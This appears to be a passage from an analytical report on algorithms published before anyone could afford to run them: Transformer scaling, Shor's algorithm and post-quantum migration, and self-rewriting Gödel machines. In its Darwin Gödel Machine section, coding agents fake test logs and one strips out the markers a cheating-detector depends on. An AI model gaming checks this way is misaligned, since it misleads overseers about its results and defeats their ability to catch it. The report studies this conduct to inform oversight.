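| Loss 3.4 above the floor | 7.9× |
| Loss 2.5 above the floor | 29× |
| 2017 compute (extrapolated) | about 77× |
| 2023 compute (extrapolated, with an early Transformer) | 352× |

By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with several components reverted to early versions improved with scale at almost the same rate. Most of the refinements researchers have made since 2017 therefore help about as much at every size, so a small trial is enough to evaluate them.

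The other scale-dependent change concerned how to spend a compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), often cited as Kaplan et al., advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model and only a little into more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, the two rules perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP but diverge at larger budgets. Later researchers traced the 2020 error, which misled the field for about two years, partly to the small size of the models in the experiments.

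Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute, switching to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling a 3.7-fold gain and the other changes they counted a 2.6-fold gain. These multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Because gains multiply, the group compares their logarithms. Measured that way, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total.

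### How far to trust the numbers

The widening gap is well supported within the range the group tested, but the large figures are extrapolations. The group's largest Transformer had half as many parameters as AlexNet. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures depend on the fitted curves staying straight over a further 60,000-fold increase in compute. When the group varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% up or down, the total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

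Some of their choices may have favoured one design or the other. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, fewer than the 200 or so that an LSTM can use. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that LSTMs predict early tokens as well as Transformers do but fall behind on later ones, so longer texts might have widened the gap. However, the LSTM's error signal ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, which could have handicapped it. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that hardly anyone has worked out how to tune LSTMs at large scale, while Transformers have had years of such work. Counting FLOP also leaves out the Transformer's most obvious advantage, parallel training, which saves time but not operations.

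The choice of baseline matters most. The MIT group used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a redesigned version whose memory updates can run in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer given the same compute, across almost five orders of magnitude up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This result calls for some caution because the team includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and because the Transformer was the 2023 Llama 2 design, which lacks later improvements. Still, the 2017 version of the LSTM seems to have lost because of particular features that people could fix, so a watcher would have been wrong to conclude that reading in order was a dead end.

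Evidence from commercial models doesn't settle how common scale-dependent improvements are. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability, but they could estimate the separate effect of compute for only three model families. They had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale, and assumed that these gains don't.

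### Losing every affordable test

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Suppose a hypothetical design gains on its rival as compute grows, as quickly as the Transformer gained on the LSTM, but only matches it at 10^22 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the design needs 13 times as much compute as its rival. At 10^21, the budget of the individual in the earlier table, it still needs about twice as much, so it would lose every test that this person could run. At 10^27 FLOP, about what GPT-6 Astra took to train, it would be 25 times more efficient.

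The individual could still notice a trend, because the disadvantage shrinks from 13 to 2 as the tests get bigger. The real comparison was similar. A single small run would have shown only a modest gain, and only a series of runs at different sizes would have shown the trend. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight GPUs, which many university groups could have managed in 2017. Such a series takes little more compute than its largest run. Runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP add up to about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, although running the same series for the rival and tuning both designs take additional compute.

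A trend from small runs is still a weak basis for a forecast. If an individual researcher misjudged the slope by a quarter, the predicted gain at 10^27 FLOP could be from about 10 to 66. The curves may also bend, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) extrapolated wrongly even with far more compute than most researchers have.

Poor tuning can also hide a good design. The gains from the MIT group's separate component tests multiply to 21.7, but the components together gave only 7.9. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original. A shelved idea tested in a system built around Transformers may likewise do poorly because it doesn't fit that system, even if the idea is good.

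Small trials can also make a method look too good. Forethought describes research in which filtering training text helps at small scale but does harm once there is enough compute. It also disputes the constant gain of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues at MIT credit to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Forethought cites two papers that both found the gain growing with scale, with estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ too much to establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that a constant 2 is too simple.

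### Half of the innovations were cheap to develop

A different kind of evidence seems to point the other way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a common type of data-centre GPU, and about half with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

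Both findings can be true, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by how much compute they save. Dozens of refinements that took little compute to discover can make up most of a list but contribute very little of the total gain. Inventing a design can also take much less compute than measuring its benefit. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which was enough to show that the design was good but not enough to measure a 352-fold gain. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling, the other big scale-dependent change, took about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much.

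Barnett's list also contains only successes. A design that lost all its small trials would not have been used in Llama 3, so we cannot tell from the list how many such designs exist. Barnett acknowledges that the totals leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an innovation holds up at scale. The totals may also overstate how much compute was necessary, since researchers with plenty of it have little reason to use less.

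The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continued, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A government or university that tested designs on a fixed set of chips could repeat fewer and fewer of the experiments that the large laboratories found persuasive.

### Researchers look where the compute is going

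The pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found may reflect researchers' choices as much as the properties of algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress has favoured large training runs because researchers expected to have ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it well.

An extreme model illustrates the effect of methods whose advantages appear only at large scale. In it, capability = min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the best known algorithm. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 has no effect. The better algorithm is then a dormant design until compute grows. If compute doubles to 20, capability rises to 400 with the better algorithm, compared with 200 with the older one.

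Cunningham and colleagues then ask why the world is not full of known designs for superintelligence that nobody can afford to run. They answer that people have no incentive to look for such designs and no way to check that they work. They offer no data for this conjecture, but the xLSTM fits it reasonably well, because an approach that most of the field had dropped became competitive after a few people kept working on it.

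If they are right, designs that need far more compute than anyone has should be fairly rare, and would tend to come from people who did not need to run them, such as theorists. The lack of successes among untried designs would also be weak evidence against them, because nobody has been able to produce one. If compute stopped growing, researchers would probably turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent, and the large-scale designs would stay untested for longer.

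Forethought expects scale-dependent methods to become harder to miss as long as compute keeps growing. It argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, and anyone who tried it would notice. Finding it would then take less skill, but would still require a training run large enough for the advantage to show. The people most likely to stumble on it would be at the few companies that routinely run experiments of that size.

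## Shor's algorithm and the attack circuits Google withheld

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking the codes that now protect most internet traffic. It needs a quantum computer, which nobody had then, and even today no machine is nearly large enough to use it against a real key. Shor's algorithm is the best-documented case of a harmful algorithm published decades before anyone could run it. Researchers have also kept recalculating what running it would require, which rarely happens with a shelved design.

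### How the attack works

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, and lets anyone check a digital signature. Each user has a public key, which everyone can see, and a private key that is extremely hard to calculate from the public one. In RSA, one of the two most common systems, the public key includes a number N, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. The usual N has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and no published method for ordinary computers comes close to factoring it.

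Shor's algorithm finds the primes indirectly, using the remainders that g, g², g³ and so on leave after division by N, for some chosen number g. The remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle usually reveals the factors. If N is 15 and g is 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the cycle length is 4. Raising 7 to half the cycle length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15.

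The cycle for a real key is far too long to list. But a quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a few thousand of them can represent every exponent at once, and the computer can calculate all the remainders in a single pass. Measuring the qubits gives only one random result, however, so Shor added a step in which most of the possible results cancel out and the measurement reveals the cycle length.

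The other common system is elliptic-curve cryptography. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself k times. Shor's algorithm can also recover k. Elliptic-curve keys are typically 256 bits, much shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer can break them.

The main obstacle is noise. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) assumed hardware that makes an error in about one of every 1,000 operations. Their attack uses about 3 billion Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. These gates account for most of the running time. Without error correction, the calculation would go wrong almost at once. Error correction spreads each "logical" qubit over hundreds of noisy physical ones and constantly checks them for errors. The attack needs about 6,200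 logical qubits, but Gidney and Ekerå estimated that running it would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million physical qubits.

### The requirement falls

Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the whole reduction came from better methods. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on n-bit numbers needed at least n logical qubits. In 2024, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher avoided this requirement by using approximate arithmetic on much smaller numbers, but their version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced the gate count more than a hundredfold and stored idle qubits more densely.

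Much of the reduction in qubits came from running the attack for longer. The 2019 attack would use 160 million qubit-hours (the number of qubits multiplied by the running time in hours), and the 2025 attack would use up to 168 million. The change still makes the attack feasible sooner, because engineers are much further from building a huge quantum computer than from running a smaller one for a week.

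Better methods have also narrowed the gap more than bigger chips have. Google's Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits in 2019, and its Willow chip had 105 in December 2024. The 2019 estimate was almost 400,000 times the number of qubits on Sycamore, and the 2025 estimate was about 10,000 times the number on Willow. The lower estimate accounts for a factor of 20 in that roughly fortyfold change, and the extra qubits account for a factor of only 2. This understates the progress in hardware, since Willow's qubits were also more reliable. In the formula for the feasibility date, *a* was about 1.65 a year for qubits, even though nobody could use the algorithm.

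The latest big reduction was for elliptic curves. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, mostly from Google, estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* what a quantum computer would need to break a 256-bit key on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One of their designs uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

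| Date of estimate | Target | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 3 billion | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 20 billion | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 70–90 million | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |

Google says its elliptic-curve result cuts the number of physical qubits needed by nearly 20-fold. The earlier estimate, about 9 million, was for a machine that computes with light, and the new one is for superconducting chips, so part of the difference may come from the hardware. The gate counts are easier to compare. The best earlier design used about 200 million Toffoli gates and more than twice as many logical qubits as Google's.

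An attacker could do half of the calculation before seeing the victim's key, and the faster design would then need about 9 minutes to finish. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes break the key in time to redirect the money. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms run 100 to 1,000 times slower. Babbush and colleagues expect that the first of these could attack only keys that stay exposed for days or longer. When theft becomes feasible therefore depends on both the machine and the kind of theft.

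Nobody knows when such a machine will exist. In June 2026, Gidney put the chance of one within years at more than 10% but not more than 50% (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*).

### Replacing the codes early

Waiting for a quantum computer before switching to new encryption would be a mistake, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the computer is available. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Some secrets are already at risk, and new encryption can't protect copies that an attacker has already made.

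The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the codes takes y years, and a quantum computer that can break them is z years away, there is a problem whenever x + y > z. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to replace its systems. If the quantum computer arrives in 2035, the hospital should have started replacing them by 2020 and finished by 2025.

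The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements in 2016. It asked cryptographers to submit post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum attacks, and then to try to break each other's. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a timeline it still updates, lists six conferences on the candidates between 2018 and 2025. NIST (2024) released the first three finished standards in August 2024.

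NIST began in 2016 without needing a reliable estimate of when the attack would become feasible. The resource estimates available then were much higher than Gidney and Ekerå's later one, which reduced the attack's total computing requirement (qubits multiplied by time) about a hundredfold. Waiting until the machine looked close would have delayed an already slow process by several years.

Replacing the old codes everywhere will take even longer than choosing new ones. A presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change digital signatures (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). It makes sense to change key agreement first, because an attacker can harvest encrypted messages now but can't forge a signature until a capable quantum computer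 exists. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029. NIST's own plan discourages RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*) and forbids them after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*), which would be 19 years after NIST began choosing replacements and 41 years after Shor's paper.

Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins behind an old type of lock that exposes the public key. Many of the owners have probably lost their private keys, and without those keys they can never move the coins to a safer lock.

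### Google's experiment with secrecy

Gidney, who works at Google, found the new elliptic-curve method in about mid-2025. He had always published such work in full, but this time some people objected. They argued that the details could help attackers more than defenders if a quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve cryptography arrived before some companies had replaced it.

Google's case for withholding the circuits (the exact sequences of quantum operations) relied on a common practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, and publishes the details only after an embargo. For software, the embargo normally lasts a few months, but researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Babbush and colleagues argued that this certainly applied to elliptic-curve cryptography. They still wanted to publish how much quantum computing the attack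 would need, because people who overestimate it may put off replacing their cryptography. But a frightening estimate with no evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that Google consulted the US government before publishing, and urges other teams to adopt the same approach.

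Google's evidence was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. A proof can show that the program ran correctly and returned 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

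In Google's version, the secret input was a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the step that Shor's algorithm repeats and that accounts for most of its computation. The program tested the circuit on about 9,000 inputs and counted its qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can run these tests because a circuit for this step uses operations that are easy to simulate. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit's data, so any change to the circuit also changed the inputs. This made it very hard to build a fake circuit that worked only on the inputs tested.

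Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a valid proof for an impossible circuit. The circuit had fewer qubits than either of Google's and supposedly no Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan, who did the work, had found two bugs in Google's program. One let him label a Toffoli gate with an invalid code, so that the program performed the operation but didn't count it. The other let him use the same qubit as both input and output, which erased its contents. A real quantum gate can't do that, because its operations have to be reversible. Readers of Google's proof had therefore been trusting its programming as well as its mathematics. Google fixed the bugs, and its own results were unaffected.

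On June 1, about two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026) published comparable circuits, with the code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. His main idea was to split the most resource-intensive part of the calculation in two. One circuit carries out a series of divisions and subtractions and records the choice made at each step, and a second circuit uses that record to build the result. Google's team had described the key technique a few months earlier in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could reconstruct the circuits from its earlier work and had not expected the secret to last the year.

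He congratulated Schrottenloher and gave three reasons for giving up on this kind of secrecy:

- Announcing a secret result attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks the attention could multiply the number of people working on such a problem a hundredfold.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. The statistician George Dantzig famously solved two open problems because he had mistaken them for homework.
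- The proof identifies who knows the secret. If quantum computers capable of the attack already existed, criminals or a hostile government could force those people to reveal it.

Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." Later events partly support his first reason. He reports that a public challenge to improve the circuits started directly because of Google's paper. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) described an open challenge in which automated research produced a point-addition circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. The smaller of Google's circuits used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) cut the whole attack to 835 logical qubits, though with about 2 billion gates. However, Schrottenloher had published his code by then, so it is hard to tell how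 much of this progress came from Google's secrecy rather than from his code.

The secret was also easy to uncover, since the main idea was already in print. A method unlike anything published might stay secret for longer. But secrecy would have to last for years to be of much use, because nobody could have run the circuits in the two months before Schrottenloher's paper, and many organisations will still be replacing their codes in the 2030s. Trail of Bits makes the related criticism that a zero-knowledge proof can show people why a fix is urgent, but the details should still be published eventually because defenders use them too.

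### AI finds new weaknesses

Later in 2026, AI models began to find cryptographic weaknesses themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used code for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was just choosing its new codes.

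On November 30 Anthropic published results about the replacements. NIST's main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes the standards more efficient but may help an attacker. Anthropic's main result was a quantum attack that uses this structure. As the size n of each structured part grows, the computation the attack needs grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible.

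The result does not break the standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also fix n at 256 and add more parts for extra security, so a result about growing n has little direct bearing on them. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum codes because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ones. It also suggested combining codes that depend on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any of them.

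Anthropic's attack is a new dormant design, but estimating when it will become feasible would be almost meaningless. If the attack started at 2^1000 operations and that number fell tenfold every year, it would take about 270 years to reach 2^100, which would still be impractical. It would therefore take a new idea, rather than steady progress, to make the attack dangerous. The panel expects improvements in the near future but doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. A reviewer should watch for new papers on the n = 256 case and ignore the price of hardware.

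The next disclosure was much more secretive. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some codes now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum codes. Eight technology companies supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

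NIST (2026) responded the next day that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition to those standards, starting with their most critical systems, and said that cryptographers urgently needed to revisit their projections because analytic tools were improving so quickly.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the public was in no immediate danger, but moved the deadline for replacing their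 own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Google had withheld its method but published how much computing power its attack would need, with evidence that outsiders could check. Anthropic and OpenAI published neither. Outsiders can't tell whether the new attacks would take a laptop or a huge data centre, so they can't estimate who could carry them out or when. The best public evidence of urgency is the companies' new deadline. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises the official silence about which codes are affected and argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

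The NSA went further and told AI laboratories to stop using AI for research on breaking encryption (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do. Soghoian calls the halt unwise and expects it to fail. The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's similar objection that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Schrottenloher's two months suggest she is right about results that depend on published ideas. They are weaker evidence about discoveries that require an unreleased AI model, because fewer people can repeat those.

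### Where AI designs are different

The history of Shor's algorithm is somewhat encouraging for people who want to track dormant AI designs. Researchers recalculated the computing resources it needs for three decades, and governments started work on a defence while the estimates were still enormous. Google's experiment also showed that a developer can publish an estimate of the resources a dangerous method needs, and some evidence for that estimate, without including the instructions.

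But cryptographers have a precise target, recovering a private key, and anyone can check the answer. They can therefore count the qubits and gates the attack needs without owning a quantum computer, and test its most computationally demanding step on an ordinary computer. Nobody can calculate from the description of an AI design how much compute it needs to become dangerous. Someone would have to train small versions and extrapolate, and extrapolation went badly wrong even for the well-studied scaling rules of 2020.

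Cryptographers also have a replacement in post-quantum codes. An organisation that has switched to one has little reason to fear Shor's algorithm, whoever builds the quantum computer. If a shelved AI design turned out to make systems much harder to oversee, developers would have no equivalent standard to adopt. They could agree not to use the design, but one company that broke the agreement could still put everyone else at risk. Early warning would therefore be less useful than in cryptography, unless somebody used the time to develop a defence.

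Hardware would also give outsiders less warning of a dangerous AI design than of a quantum attack. A quantum computer with half a million qubits would have thousands of times as many as Willow, and its builders would have to solve engineering problems that many other groups are following closely. A company that wanted to try a shelved AI design could often use chips it already owned, and outsiders would probably see nothing unusual.

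## The Gödel machine, revived without its proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber specified a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, and nobody has built a practical one. In 2025 a team built a program that rewrites itself without such proofs. It tests each new version on programming problems instead, and a run costs about $22,000. The team called it the Darwin Gödel Machine, but computers had still not caught up with Schmidhuber's original idea.

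### A program that proves before it changes

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a single life of T time steps. It starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, and a proof searcher, which looks for ways to improve the software. The machine receives rewards as it goes along. Its goal, or utility, is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

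u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The designer also supplies axioms, the statements that the machine may take for granted in its proofs. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the designer knows about the environment, how rewards arise, and the machine's own starting code. The machine then repeats three steps:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code.
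2. It tries to prove that running this program now would give higher utility than carrying on as before.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the program, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search for other changes. To make a change, the machine therefore has to prove that making it now is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. The machine has to account for how a change affects all later ones, whereas a program that accepted every small improvement could get stuck with a mediocre design.

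Despite its name, the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove. The theorem also protects the goal as written, even if the designer meant something else. The machine can replace its utility function only if doing so scores higher under the old one. Schmidhuber notes that if endlessly repeating one pleasurable action earned the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and do only that.

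### Why it stayed on paper

The proof searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs less time. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of *l* instructions gets about K^−*l* of the total time. If that program needs t steps to produce its proof, the search takes roughly t × K^*l* steps. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor of K^*l*, which can be enormous.

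For example, with 64 instructions and a program 20 instructions long, K^*l* is about 10^36. That is over a billion times the number of operations used to train GPT-6 Astra, even before multiplying by t. If affordable compute grew fourfold a year, each extra instruction would add three years to the wait. Schmidhuber points out that some simple tasks have short, trivial proofs, and that the machine could speed up its own proof searcher. But it would have to find the first proof with the original, slow searcher. Nobody knows how long the shortest useful program would be for a realistic task, so nobody can calculate when the design would become feasible.

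More compute would not supply the axioms either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes software. Even if the tool seems bound to help, it may confuse the system, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. Proving that it helps would require a formal description of how the model behaves, which nobody has. Better theorem provers would speed up the search for a proof but would not provide that description.

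Schmidhuber answered doubts about automated proof by arguing that important proofs increasingly relied on it and that humans face the same fundamental limits. In 2006 he acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet. He and a colleague described an attempt at one in 2012.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in May 2025, is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. A coding agent is itself code, so improving it is another programming task. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

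Each round starts with a parent from an archive of earlier versions. OpenAI's o1 model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new version on up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

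An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it has. Under the team's formula, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20% and has none. Keeping weak versions was useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent could edit individual passages instead of whole files, and could try a task several times and pick the best attempt. The team also tested its agents with other language models and on a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

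| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The 30-point gain is far too large to be luck, but the gain in the last row could be. The best hand-built open-source agent checked by the SWE-bench organisers scored 51.0% on the same tasks, so the system roughly matched human designers. It also beat two simpler versions, one in which the starting agent made all the changes and one without an archive. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as either version, which cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison somewhat favours it. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

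### Safeguards, and an agent that cheated

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on. They set time limits and restricted access to the web. The agents could change their own Python code, but not the language model's parameters or the rules for choosing parents. People monitored the changes, and the archive kept a record of them. The team found cheating but no malicious behaviour.

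Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing its code passing tests that the agent had never run. The agent later read the log and treated the result as real. The team then tried to make the system fix this problem. The agents' code inserted special markers whenever an agent actually used a tool, and a checker searched for those markers in the language model's own text, where they would indicate faked tool use.

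One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the fake tool use. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had removed the markers the checker needed to detect the faking, despite instructions to leave them alone. The team had hidden the checker's code after finding that agents cheated more often when they could read it. People discovered the trick by reading the recorded changes.

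A proof requirement would not have prevented this. If the designer had made that score the utility function, a Gödel machine could have correctly proved that removing the markers would raise the score. Proofs would have protected better against changes that look good only because of a lucky test result, or that help now and do damage later.

### Successors with fewer limits, and some with more

Later systems removed some of the remaining restrictions. *Hyperagents* (2026) made the procedure for generating changes editable too. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, so the objective can change between stages of the search. This helps with tasks such as writing papers, which have no fixed test. Schmidhuber's machine could have changed its objective only after proving that the old objective favoured the switch. *Mendel Gödel Machine*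 followed in August 2026.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 stays closer to the original in one respect, because it rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true rating would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, they have to estimate it from the descendants they have tested.

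*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to restore part of the guarantee. The system compares each candidate with the current version on fresh tests and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. The user sets a limit, say 5%, on the chance of ever adopting a change that does not help. The first comparison is allowed a 2.5% chance of such a mistake, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. In a simulation where candidates only had to pass a brief screening, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that did not help.

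The new guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed kind of test, not whether waiting would have been better. It holds only if the program cannot edit its own verifier. Strong evidence is also expensive. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 2,400 tests are enough for a 90% chance of confirming a ten-point improvement in the first comparison. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, that many tests of one candidate would cost about $14,000. More efficient statistical tests could reduce this, but a team with a limited budget would still have reason to accept weaker evidence.

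Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that proofs can also fail to protect a program if they prove the wrong thing. They study a learner that has to prove only that a change brings an immediate gain. Each change may let the learner fit more complicated patterns, and so match its existing data better. If nothing limits this complexity, the learner can lose any guarantee that its conclusions hold for new data. They propose capping the complexity according to the amount of data and requiring each version to beat the last by a set margin on separate data.

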